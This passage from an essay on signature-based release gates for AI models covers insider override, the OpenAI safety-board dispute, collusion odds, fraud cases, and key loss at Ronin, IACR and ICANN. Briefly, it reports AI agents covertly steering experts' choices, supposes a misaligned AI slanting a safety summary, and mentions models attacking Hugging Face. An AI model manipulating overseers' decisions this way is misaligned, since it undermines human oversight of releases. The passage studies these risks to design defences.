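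Google has used a related system for its own software for years. *Binary Authorization for Borg* (2019) describes a check that runs when a program is about to start on the company's servers, to confirm that its code has been reviewed. Engineers can bypass the check in an emergency, but the bypass leaves a record for others to examine. Google's use of it shows that such a gate can work at a very large scale. However, Google built the system to reduce the risk from individual employees, and nothing in the design suggests that it would stop an order from the top of the company.

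The people who can override a release system are the engineers who maintain its code, the administrators who run the servers, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers to run them elsewhere. At the fictional developer, all of them answer to the chief executive. An administrator could also install a false roster.

The company can make an override harder by requiring someone on the safety staff to approve each change to the release system's code. It could also encrypt the weights and store the decryption key in a hardware security module that releases the key only when a quorum has signed. But researchers need working copies of a model to test and improve it long before release, so decrypted weights will exist somewhere inside the company.

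An outside company could run the check instead. Many AI developers rent servers from cloud companies, which could refuse to offer a model to the public without a valid approval. Refusing could lose the cloud company revenue from a large customer, and it may also own part of the developer, so a contract or a law would probably have to require it to refuse. For models that people download, users' own software could run the check.

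Even without outside help, the gate means a chief executive could release a model without approval only by explicitly ordering a safety control switched off and having at least one engineer do it. That engineer could refuse or report the order, and the keyholders would receive a notice. A chief executive willing to do this openly can still release the model.

### The Deployment Safety Board dispute

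In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed new models before release. Sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI addressed whether Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had misrepresented the need for the safety board's approval.

Sam Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the board, according to her video deposition played in court on 6 May 2026 (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

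Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, had included the episode in a 52-page memo to the independent directors before they dismissed Altman in November 2023. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* of 1 October 2025 identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever told OpenAI's lawyer that the screenshots in that part of the memo all came from Murati and that he had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board, or whether Altman had supported or opposed that. He said he had learned nothing that changed his view, but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

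Peters reports that when the technology site The Verge asked Altman why the board had lost trust in him, he said the directors could answer that better. No detailed account from him of the exchange with Murati appears to be public, so her testimony is the main first-hand evidence. She now runs a competing company, but she also criticised the directors' decision to dismiss Altman, so she was not simply taking their side. She described a "misalignment" between what the two men told her, which leaves some room for a misunderstanding. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury found for Altman and OpenAI, but Musk's case was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, and the verdict did not settle who was right about the safety board.

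If OpenAI's release system had required the board's signature, nobody could have released the model based only on a remark about the lawyers' opinion. An exemption would have needed a signed statement from Kwon, which Murati could have read instead of asking him. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports that Murati told the court Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person". Sending the same signed text to every keyholder would make such contradictions harder.

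A signing rule would not have shown what Altman said to Murati or whether he believed it. Nobody is alleged to have signed a false approval in this episode. The rule would have settled whether GPT-4 Turbo, a revised version of GPT-4, was different enough to need a new review only if OpenAI had written down the answer beforehand. A valid signature from the board would not have shown that its review was any good. Helen Toner, a former director, described its methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

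Signatures would have been more useful in an earlier episode. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports that she had asked for the documentation. If that account is right, a director with direct access to a log containing a signed approval for each feature could have found the discrepancy without asking management.

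According to the same history of the dispute, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman did not mention the test to the directors. A check on OpenAI's own servers would not necessarily have stopped a partner that could run the model itself. Every company with a copy of the weights would need to apply the same rule.

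## Collusion, pressure and dependence among signers

The chief executive of the fictional developer needs two other signatures, from the head of safety and a director, to release the model on 10 March with a valid approval. Asking for them may be easier than forging them. A signature verifies the same way whether the signer was convinced, frightened or not paying attention.

Collusion means that keyholders agree, or are brought, to sign something the rule was meant to prevent. Sometimes they want the same thing as the chief executive, as when a director with a large shareholding thinks an early launch justifies a false record. Coercion involves a threat, such as a hint to the head of safety that they will lose their job if they refuse. Deference is when a director signs because the head of safety already has, without forming a view of the result. Capture is slower. After some years alongside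 management, a keyholder comes to judge problems as management does, without realizing that they have been influenced.

A rule against dismissal helps a frightened head of safety, but it does nothing about a director who never opened the file.

### What independence is worth

Two keyholders are independent if learning that one has given way doesn't change the probability that the other has. A calculation shows why independence matters more than the number of keyholders. Suppose the chief executive wants a false approval, and each of the other four keyholders independently gives way with probability 0.05. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often heads of safety or directors give way.

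Under the role-based rule, the chief executive needs the head of safety and at least one of the three directors. All three directors hold out with probability 0.95³, or about 0.857, so the rule fails with probability:

0.05 × (1 − 0.95³) ≈ 0.007

Under 3-of-5, any two of the other four will do. The chance of getting at least two is one minus the chance of getting none or exactly one:

1 − 0.95⁴ − 4 × 0.05 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.014

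The role-based rule fails half as often as the 3-of-5 rule. Any combination of signers that could defeat it could also defeat 3-of-5, so it is at least as strong against a dishonest chief executive, whatever the probabilities.

Now add a 0.02 chance of a single event that brings every keyholder round at once, such as a funding crisis or a misleading briefing that all of them believe. If the event happens, the approval goes through. If it does not, the earlier sums apply:

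Role-based rule: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.007 ≈ 0.027

3-of-5: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.014 ≈ 0.034

About three quarters of the remaining risk under the role-based rule now comes from the shared event, and extra signers barely touch it.

| Arrangement | Chance of failure, keyholders independent | With the shared event added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role-based rule, one director | 0.007 | 0.027 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.014 | 0.034 |
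| Role-based rule, two directors | 0.0004 | 0.020 |
| Role-based rule, all three directors | 0.000006 | 0.020 |
| Role-based rule, one director, shared event half as likely | 0.007 | 0.017 |

Requiring a second director makes independent failure about twenty times less likely but lowers the total probability of failure only from 0.027 to 0.020. Halving the chance of the shared event instead lowers the total to 0.017 without adding any signers.

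Deference has a similar effect. If the directors sign whatever the head of safety signs, the chief executive has to win over only one person, and the rule fails with probability 0.05 even without a shared event. The head of safety may also be easier to sway than a director. If the head of safety gives in with probability 0.30 and each director with probability 0.05, the role-based rule fails with probability 0.043 and 3-of-5 with 0.048, so requiring the head of safety's signature reduces the risk very little unless that person is protected.

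Dependence among signers can also help the company. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines in a room where everyone else had secretly agreed to give the same wrong answer. They went along with the group in about a third of the trials. When one other person gave the right answer, they went along with the group only about a quarter as often. If the head of safety's signed dissent is attached to the approval, a director who reads it has a similar ally.

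### How often the people around a chief executive go along

Accounting fraud cases give some idea of how people who sign alongside a chief executive behave. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010), a study commissioned by COSO, a group of US accounting bodies, examined 347 companies that the SEC accused of fraudulent reporting in enforcement releases from 1998 to 2007. The SEC named the chief executive in 72% of the cases, the finance chief in 65%, and at least one of them in 89%.

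By those figures, it named both in about 48%, so when it named the chief executive, it also named the finance chief about two thirds of the time. The finance chief is the nearest equivalent to a head of safety because both are senior officers, usually chosen by the chief executive, and the finance chief's job includes vouching for the company's financial figures.

Two thirds is far above 0.05, but it does not measure how often finance chiefs give in, because the SEC had no case to bring if a finance chief refused and the fraud never happened. The SEC's releases also allege "some level of involvement", and courts had convicted only a little over 10% of the chief executives and finance chiefs within two years of the end of the investigations. The figures do show that when a false report got out, the second senior signer had often not resisted.

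Beasley and colleagues compared the boards of companies the SEC had accused with those of similar companies it had not. They found relatively few differences, and some were the opposite of what one might expect. Perhaps most boards had by then adopted the same outward form. Either way, a company cannot assume that directors who look independent on paper will behave differently under pressure from those who do not.

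For smaller frauds, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, surveys its members about cases they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories.

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

ACFE suggests that people working together can get round controls more easily, which would explain part of the pattern. Larger schemes may also need more people. The data cover only detected frauds, and the members who answer the survey are not a random sample. Still, half the frauds in the data had at least two participants, which does not fit a control designed on the assumption that accomplices are rare. Collusion was less common in Western Europe and in the United States and Canada than elsewhere.

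Losses rose with the number of people colluding, but rose even more with seniority. Owners and executives committed 16% of the frauds, with a median loss of $475,000, compared with about $50,000 for ordinary employees.

### WorldCom's accountants

At WorldCom, a US telephone company that collapsed in 2002, staff entered false figures under orders. In October 2000, the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, wanted to reduce reported costs by $828 million. The controller passed his instruction to Betty Vinson and Troy Normand, two accountants who thought it was wrong. They made the entries and then drafted letters of resignation, but stayed after Sullivan told them that it would not happen again and that he would take responsibility.

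The following year they moved billions of dollars of operating costs into accounts for long-term investments, which made profits look higher. Both pleaded guilty in 2002. Vinson, the main earner in her family, later served five months in prison. Sullivan was sentenced to five years after testifying against the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, who was sentenced to twenty-five years.

Personal signing keys would not have stopped Vinson, because her signature on each entry would have been genuine. They might have made her position worse by tying the fraud more firmly to her than to Sullivan, who gave his orders in conversation. The tester in the 3 March example could end up in the same position if the chief executive presses for a "correction" to the score. A correction should therefore name the person who asked for it, and that person should sign it too. If an executive refuses to sign the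 instruction, the tester has good reason to refuse as well.

WorldCom's internal auditors uncovered the entries. Their head, Cynthia Cooper, reported to Sullivan day to day but could also go to the board's audit committee. In June 2002, Sullivan asked her to postpone her review, and she went to the committee's chairman instead. The company announced a $3.8 billion misstatement about two weeks later.

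### Who controls the head of safety

The chief executive can hire and dismiss the head of safety and usually sets their pay. Much of that pay may be in shares, which could lose value if a release slips by months. The head of safety could therefore lose money as well as their job by refusing to sign.

Replacing the person does not help if the chief executive picks the replacement, as HealthSouth's run of five guilty finance chiefs suggests.

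A chief executive can also leave the head of safety in place but rearrange the staff who supply the evidence. Such changes can be hard for outsiders to judge, as the dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, shows. The *Financial Times* reported that the change came weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face, and that OpenAI described it as streamlining before a stock-market listing. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risks and for cyberattacks.

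OpenAI told Constantin that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The newspaper did not withdraw its report, but the two accounts agree on much of the division of labour.

OpenAI's answer is partly convincing, because one person above all three areas can see all the evidence and could hold a single key for it. But that person relies on leaders whose teams management can reorganize at any time. If the team's head had held a signing key, abolishing the post would have required a new signer roster signed by the directors.

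OpenAI did not publicly announce two earlier changes to the post when they happened. In July 2024, it moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 to build healthcare applications, a change he described as his own choice. The company also said in 2025 that the leadership of its Safety Advisory Group would rotate in one-year terms, to balance continuity with fresh perspectives. Rotation makes capture less likely because nobody stays long enough to settle in, but a chair who wants to stay on has to please whoever decides on the appointment each year.

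### Who elects the directors

Stock exchange rules count directors as independent if they have no material ties to the company, such as a recent job there, regardless of who put them on the board. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so he can decide who sits on the board. A director there may count as independent and still owe the seat to the chief executive. If all three directors in the 3 March example were in that position, the chief executive could replace a stubborn one at the next shareholders' meeting, or sooner.

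Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust lets people who own no stake in the company choose some of its directors. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, the Trust would eventually elect a majority of the board, and it can replace the directors it elects. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. A chief executive who wanted a more pliable director in one of the Trust's seats would have to persuade the trustees.

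Three things limit this protection. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Directors elected by the Trust still owe duties to stockholders, as Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, pointed out in 2024, although they may weigh the public interest against profit because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. The trustees also learn about models mostly from company briefings. A director chosen by the Trust could be free of the chief executive's influence and still believe a slanted account of the 3 March test.

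Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the White House accord leaves open who qualifies as an outside assessor, what independence requires and how companies should handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but her objection applies equally to directors who hold keys. A company could publish, for each director, who can remove them, who sets their pay, what they gain if the model ships, and where they get their information.

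### Five days in November 2023

Directors can also yield to people who neither pay nor appoint them. On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Three of the four were outsiders with no shares in the company, so by the usual tests of independence they were well placed to resist him.

The pressure came from staff and investors. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that deal in doubt. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed the letter. By 22 November, the company had agreed to bring Altman back, and only one of the four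 directors who had dismissed him kept a seat.

This is close to the shared event in the calculations above, because one episode changed every director's position within days. The directors may still have been wrong to dismiss Altman. They had explained little in public, and employees may have had good reasons to want him back. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, a law firm's review concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, and that Altman's conduct did not require it.

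No safety record was at stake that week, and 700 employees would have been very unlikely to sign a letter demanding that someone change a 14 to an 8 in such a record. They might well sign one demanding that the company release now and add the safeguards later. The roster rule, which requires three keyholders to approve any change of director, would not have helped either, because directors who resign as part of a settlement would probably also approve their successors.

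### Nine keys, one company

The number of keys can also be misleading, because one party may control most of them. The Ronin bridge let players of the online game *Axie Infinity* move cryptocurrency between two networks. Nine computers, called validators, each held a key, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five. In March 2022, thieves took about $620 million from the bridge, and the FBI blamed North Korea.

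1. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators.
2. In November 2021, when heavy traffic was slowing the network, the Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's community that ran a fifth validator, let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf.
3. Sky Mavis stopped using the arrangement in December, but nobody withdrew the permission.
4. The attackers broke into Sky Mavis's systems and took control of its four keys. Through the old permission, they obtained the fifth signature.
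5. On 23 March they made two withdrawals. Sky Mavis found out six days later, when a user could not withdraw funds.

At Bybit, the signers held separate keys but relied on the same web page. At Ronin, one company, Sky Mavis, had come to control enough of the keys itself, so a rule that appeared to require five break-ins needed only one. Sky Mavis later raised the threshold to eight of nine and recruited more outside validators. The outside validators were the more important change, because a higher threshold adds little protection when one company controls the keys.

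An AI developer could drift into the same position without meaning to. Suppose the company secretary keeps the signing devices of two directors who travel a lot, and the head of safety lets a deputy in the chief executive's office sign during a busy week. The roster still lists five people, but the chief executive's staff can now complete a quorum without any of the other four. Ideally, nobody should sign for a keyholder. If a developer does allow it, each permission should appear on the roster with an expiry date. An outside auditor should also check each year who physically holds each device.

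### Signers who read the same summary

Signers with separate keys, employers and devices can still depend on the same account of the evidence. A director is unlikely to read twenty long transcripts of a model attempting dangerous tasks, and instead reads a summary, increasingly one written by an AI system.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research paper (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), describes how AI developers are passing work, review and decisions to AI agents. It reports that people still make the important go/no-go decisions, but AI systems already summarise, filter and analyse the findings of safety tests. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on the company's most-used internal platform. After further filtering and summarising, people review about 50 of them. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate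 the summarising and human review steps.

They also cite a trial by three Anthropic researchers, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, on how AI agents shape experts' judgment calls in research. The researchers covertly assigned each agent an option to favour, and the people it was helping chose that option 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues do not say how often people would have chosen it unaided, so the figure alone does not show how much the agents influenced them. Choosing between research options is also quite different from approving a release. But the trial is relevant to the danger that a human decision will match the preference of whatever prepared the options.

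In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, which often comes from knowing more. A director with a signing key has formal authority, but if the director knows only what one summary contains, the person or system that wrote the summary has real authority.

A summary of the 3 March test could be slanted without containing a false sentence. It could open with the six failed tasks and describe several of the fourteen successes as "partial". The head of safety, the chief executive and all three directors might read it and honestly conclude that the result was close enough to the threshold to allow a release. A badly designed or misaligned AI system could produce this slant without any executive being dishonest. In the sums above, this is another shared event, and adding signers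 would not make it less likely.

Experience offers less protection against outside influence than people suppose. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news outlet, describes a study in which 50 professional mammogram readers interpreted cases with and without computer help. The six most skilled were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers with the help. In another study, manipulated prices in property listings swayed estate agents as much as they swayed students, but the agents mostly denied it.

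The easiest remedy is to have at least one required signer work from the raw results. The head of safety could count the fourteen successes in the file the tester signed on 3 March and sign that count. A director could talk to the tester for ten minutes without management in the room. If the company uses AI summaries, different signers could get theirs from models built by different developers, which are less likely to miss the same things.

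Pistillo and colleagues propose testing the human decision-makers as well. A company would plant flawed proposals among the real ones and publish the share that the decision-makers reject. US airport security already does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose contents only the examiner knows. At the fictional developer, an outside assessor might send signers a summary reading "8 of 20" with a raw file that shows 14, and see who notices before anything takes effect. Signers who suspect a test will read more carefully than usual, so the results would overstate their usual care. Because developers approve only a few models a month, such tests would also be easy to spot and take a long time to produce useful numbers.

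### Protecting the people who hold keys

The most direct way to protect signers from coercion is to take the power of dismissal away from the chief executive. Under the European Union's Capital Requirements Directive, a bank cannot remove its head of risk management without the approval of its board in its supervisory role. The head of risk management can also go to that board directly. An AI developer could apply the same rule to its head of safety, and should extend it to pay, budget and staff, because a chief executive who cannot dismiss the head of safety could still take away the testing team.

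Data protection law uses a weaker rule. A European company may not dismiss its data protection officer for doing the job, but it can generally dismiss them for other reasons. Any dispute is then about the real reason for the dismissal, as it has been with the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, who call the company's reasons pretexts. If the board must consent beforehand, people other than the chief executive consider the decision while the head of safety is still in post.

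A single fixed term reduces the pressure further, because the holder has no reappointment to hope for. The head of the US Government Accountability Office, for example, serves one fifteen-year term. Four or five years would suit a head of safety better, because technical knowledge dates quickly and a long stay makes capture more likely. The company must still be able to remove a signer who is incompetent and immediately lock out one who is leaking model weights. It can suspend a signer's access at once and let the directors decide whether to replace their key.

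Pay matters as much as tenure. If the head of safety holds shares, the company could restrict sales to fixed dates well away from any release, or pay a larger part of the salary in cash. Some able candidates would turn down those terms if a rival offered shares.

Every change of keyholder should come with a signed explanation, modeled on the US rule for listed companies that change auditors. The company must report the change within four business days, disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor, and ask the departing auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. A change of auditor can itself be a warning sign. Beasley and colleagues found that 26% of the companies accused of fraud had changed auditors between their last clean accounts and their last fraudulent ones, compared with 12% of similar companies over the same period.

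When a head of safety leaves, the new roster would include the reason for the change, signed by the directors who approved it, and a statement signed by the person leaving, who must be free to write it. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public, and Altman apologised. A keyholder's contract should rule out such terms from the start.

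Reporting channels catch misconduct that signatures miss. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the ACFE survey, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Whistleblowers now use web forms and email more often than telephone hotlines. The WorldCom case suggests that these channels should lead to a director. Cooper had one to go to, while Vinson and Normand took their doubts up a chain of command that ended with the man giving the orders. At an AI developer, the tester should be able to write to a director whom the chief executive did not choose, and to attach the signed file from 3 March.

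Deference calls for something different. Before anyone signs, each keyholder could record a provisional verdict that the others cannot yet read. If the verdict is v, the keyholder's device picks a long random number r and publishes only the hash:

c = H(v, r)

Once all the hashes are in, each keyholder reveals their verdict v and random number r, and anyone can check them against the hash c. Without the random number, a colleague could hash "approve" and "refuse" and see which one matched. The keyholders then discuss the evidence and sign their final decisions. A director who changes from "refuse" to "approve" gives a reason, and the provisional verdicts stay in the record. The procedure prevents a director from simply copying the head of safety's provisional verdict, but it cannot stop the chief executive from pressing both of them beforehand.

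How durable these protections are depends on the document that contains them. A board can usually amend its own policies by a simple vote, and a court that finds the head of safety was dismissed in breach of contract is more likely to award money than reinstatement. A company that wanted to bind its future leadership could write the protections into its charter, or into an agreement with a regulator or a body like Anthropic's Trust, so that removing them would require the consent of someone outside the board.

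## Lost keys, absent signers and emergencies

Each required signature makes a dishonest approval harder, but it also adds a way for an honest company to be locked out of a release. Suppose the fictional developer's model had completed only four of the twenty tasks on 3 March, well below the threshold of ten, and everyone wanted to release it on 10 March. The role-based rule would still block the release if the head of safety had lost their signing device.

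### Why a signature might be missing

The release system sees only that a valid signature is missing. The right response depends on the reason.

| What has happened | Who can still sign with the key | What the company should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The keyholder has lost the key | Nobody | Revoke the key and replace it |
| Someone has stolen the key | The thief, and perhaps the keyholder | Revoke the key at once and check everything signed since the keyholder last had sole control of it |
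| The keyholder is away | The keyholder, on returning | Wait, or ask a deputy |
| The keyholder has left the company | The former keyholder | Take the key off the signer roster that day and appoint a successor |
| The keyholder refuses | The keyholder | Record the dissent and do not release the model |

When a signer leaves a device in a taxi, nobody knows at first whether it has been stolen, so the company should assume that it has and revoke its key immediately. An unnecessary revocation causes a few days' inconvenience, but a thief could use a key that is still valid to sign an approval.

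Rules that let a deputy sign for an absent head of safety must not let the deputy override a refusal. Otherwise, a chief executive who had been refused could tell the directors that the head of safety was unreachable and ask the deputy to sign. If the head of safety signs a refusal, the release system can reject a deputy's signature for that model. Silence after a deadline should not count as consent either, because the chief executive could then get approval by waiting for the head of safety to go on holiday.

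### How often a quorum is available

Suppose that each of the five keyholders is unavailable 5% of the time, or about 18 days a year, and that their absences are independent. The 5% is illustrative. The role-based rule needs both officers and at least one director:

0.95 × 0.95 × (1 − 0.05³) ≈ 0.902

Under 3-of-5, the company can still approve a release with nobody, one person or two people away:

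0.95⁵ + 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ + 10 × 0.05² × 0.95³ ≈ 0.999

So a quorum is available about 90.2% of the time under the role-based rule and 99.9% under 3-of-5. The two officers account for almost all of the difference, since all three directors would be away together only about one day in 8,000.

A company that has spent months preparing a model can usually wait three days for a signer to return from a conference, so 90.2% availability is less bad than it sounds. Long illnesses and lost keys are more serious. Absences also cluster, because a holiday or an epidemic keeps several people away at once, so the availability of a 3-of-5 scheme would be lower than 99.9%.

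### Deputies

If the head of safety and the chief executive each have one deputy, who is also unavailable 5% of the time, each office is empty only 0.25% of the time:

(1 − 0.05²)² × (1 − 0.05³) ≈ 0.995

But if safety has a deputy, the chief executive can try to persuade either of two people. In the earlier collusion calculation, each keyholder independently gave way with probability 0.05. The chance that at least one of two safety officers gives way is 1 − 0.95², or 0.0975, so the chance of a false approval nearly doubles, from about 0.007 to 0.014. A deputy for the chief executive makes no difference here, because the chief executive already wants the approval.

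| Rule | Quorum available | Days a year without a quorum | Chance of a false approval, keyholders independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-of-5 | 99.9% | Less than 1 | 0.014 |
| Role-based, one director | 90.2% | 36 | 0.007 |
| Role-based, all three directors | 77.4% | 83 | 0.000006 |
| Role-based, one director, two deputies | 99.5% | 2 | 0.014 |
| Role-based, two directors, two deputies | 98.8% | 4 | 0.0007 |

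If the company names two deputies and requires a second director to sign, it is locked out less often than under the original rule, and a false approval is about ten times less likely. Directors are easier to add as required signers than officers because any two of the three directors can sign. Events that affect several signers at once, like those in the earlier calculations, would shrink this improvement.

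The calculation also assumes that the deputy resists pressure as firmly as the head of safety. A deputy who hopes for promotion, and knows that the chief executive will have a say in it, might be more likely to give way. If the deputy gives way with probability 0.30, the chance of a false approval with one director rises to 0.048.

Some restrictions would reduce this risk. The directors should approve the deputy in advance, and the roster should list the deputy by name. The deputy's signature could take effect after a 48-hour delay, during which the head of safety receives a notice and can block it from a phone. The deputy's authority should also end when the head of safety leaves. Otherwise the chief executive could dismiss the head of safety and get the deputy's signature without waiting for the directors to accept a successor.

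Letting a deputy sign for the chief executive raises a different problem, because the chief executive's approval includes a statement that they know of no other result that would change the finding. A deputy who had not been told about a second test could honestly sign that statement. The statement should therefore come from the chief executive, who can sign it before travelling. If the chief executive is too ill to sign, the directors could ask the heads of the research teams for the same statement.

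### An election that nobody could count

If the head of safety loses a signing key, anyone can still check the approvals they signed with it, because checking needs only the public key. The company can't sign anything new with the lost key, but it can issue a replacement. But if every copy of a decryption key is lost, nobody can read the encrypted files it unlocks again.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a scholarly society, had this problem with its 2025 election, which it ran on Helios, an online voting system that encrypts ballots. Three members of its election committee each held part of the key, and Helios needed all three parts to reveal the result (IACR, 2025). The rule was meant to stop any two of them from colluding to read votes or learn the outcome. Two supplied their parts, but the third had irretrievably lost his, which the society called an honest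 mistake. On 21 November, it declared the election void and began a new one with the same candidates and voters, to run until 20 December.

IACR said it would move to a 2-of-3 rule and give the keyholders a written procedure to follow before and during the election. heise online's *WTF* remarked that the cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out, a priority the new rule reverses. Readers of Schneier's (2025) blog post *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* pointed out that two keyholders could now collude. One suggested a 3-of-5 rule, which would withstand two colluders or two lost keys but require two more keyholders.

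The society's rules did not require such a fragile arrangement. IACR's *Bylaws of the International Association For Cryptologic Research* (2025) call for an election committee of at least three members and at least two independent people to verify the count. They also let the society return to paper ballots, which need no keys, at any time without asking its members.

IACR's members could vote again, which delayed the result by a month. An AI developer that encrypted a model's weights and lost the decryption key might have to train the model again. Developers that encrypt weights should split a backup of the decryption key into shares and set the threshold low enough that they can still recover the key if a few shares are lost.

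No executive's share of a key should be necessary to read a safety record. If reading the record of 3 March required the chief executive's share, the chief executive could destroy the evidence by discarding the share and claiming to have lost it, and nobody could prove that the loss was deliberate.

### Ceremonies for the internet's root key

The internet's naming system, DNS, turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. DNSSEC signatures let software detect forged answers, and trust in them starts with one key for the top level of the system, the root. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), a function of the nonprofit ICANN, uses this key at formal ceremonies, normally held about every three months, at secure sites in California and Virginia.

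IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outside keyholders, called Crypto Officers, to activate a device containing the root zone key, so the device could still be activated with four absent. The Crypto Officers must come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with ICANN, its subsidiary PTI, or Verisign, the company that maintains the root's data.

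In February 2020, a safe that would not open delayed IANA's 40th root key signing ceremony in California, although the keyholders were ready. Staff found the fault during routine maintenance on 11 February, the day before the ceremony was due (IANA, *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed*, 2020). Kim Davies of IANA reported that his team first told everyone affected, then briefed the keyholders on the repair and a new date (*Update on Root KSK Ceremony 40*, 2020). The repair took longer than planned. Late on 15 February, Davies announced that the safe was open and that the ceremony would start at about midnight UTC, three days late (*Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*, 2020).

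IANA expected no interruption to DNSSEC. It had a complete replica site in Virginia, and ICANN normally prepares the signed keys a quarter in advance, according to Domain Incite (2020), a trade blog. The next ceremony, planned for April, fell during the pandemic. Domain Incite warned that DNSSEC checks would start to fail in July without it.

ICANN kept attendance at its modified key-signing ceremony to a minimum. Four outside keyholders sent ICANN's staff the physical keys to their safe-deposit boxes so that the staff could stand in for them, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). The Register (2020) reported that the staff had considered drilling the boxes open. The ceremony would produce signatures for nine months instead of three, because nobody knew when the next normal one could take place.

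For that ceremony, ICANN's staff held the means to activate a key that outsiders normally help to control. This seems a reasonable exception, since the four keyholders had cooperated and ICANN had announced the arrangement beforehand. Preparing nine months of signatures also made it less likely that ICANN would need the exception again. But the company in the example would need to end any such exception when the emergency ended. At the Ronin bridge, a temporary permission that nobody withdrew let thieves obtain their fifth signature.

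An AI developer cannot copy ICANN's practice of signing a quarter ahead, because a safety approval depends on tests that have not yet happened. But it can decide in advance which older version its servers should return to if something goes wrong. And if all three directors sign receipts for each test record, as the earlier section on approvals proposed, a director whose device has stopped working will find out long before a release.

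### Replacing keys without a master copy

The IT department could prevent lockouts by keeping a copy of everyone's signing key, but the chief executive could then get at the copies, and every keyholder would have an excuse to disown a signature. NIST's key management guidance generally advises against backing up private signing keys for a similar reason. Replacing a key is safer than recovering it:

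1. The head of safety reports the loss to the directors in person or on a video call, since a thief could send an email.
2. The company revokes the old key from a stated time.
3. The head of safety creates a new key on a new device, without the IT department's help.
4. Each director confirms with the head of safety that the new public key is genuine, and all three sign the new roster.
5. The old public key stays in the earlier rosters, so that anyone can still check the approvals it signed.

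The fourth step can cause a delay. A roster change needs three of the four keyholders other than the chief executive, so if the head of safety loses their key, all three directors have to sign. If each director is absent 5% of the time, all three are available only about 86% of the time. If two of the four keyholders lose their keys at the same time, nobody can change the roster.

A spare device would solve most of this. Each keyholder could have a second device with a different key, kept in a bank box that the company cannot open, and the roster would list both keys under one name. For a worse loss, an outside body such as an auditor could hold a recovery key that can only help restore keyholders. It would work only together with the remaining roster keys, after two weeks' notice to everyone on the roster. For the root key, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024)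 also lists the Recovery Key Share Holders separately from the Crypto Officers who take part in normal signing.

When a keyholder leaves, it matters whether the board approves a replacement before or after they start. IACR's bylaws let its president fill a vacant office, with the board approving the choice "as soon as possible" afterwards. That may suit a scholarly society, but at the fictional developer the directors have to sign before a new head of safety's key works, even if the post stays empty for a few weeks. They could make the deputy acting head in the meantime, which also takes all three signatures.

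### An emergency override

Written rules for emergencies are better than improvised ones, because people under pressure tend to take whatever shortcut is available. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) has separate procedures for unavailable sites, unavailable keyholders, a compromised key and a lost key. A developer's override for safety approvals could work like this:

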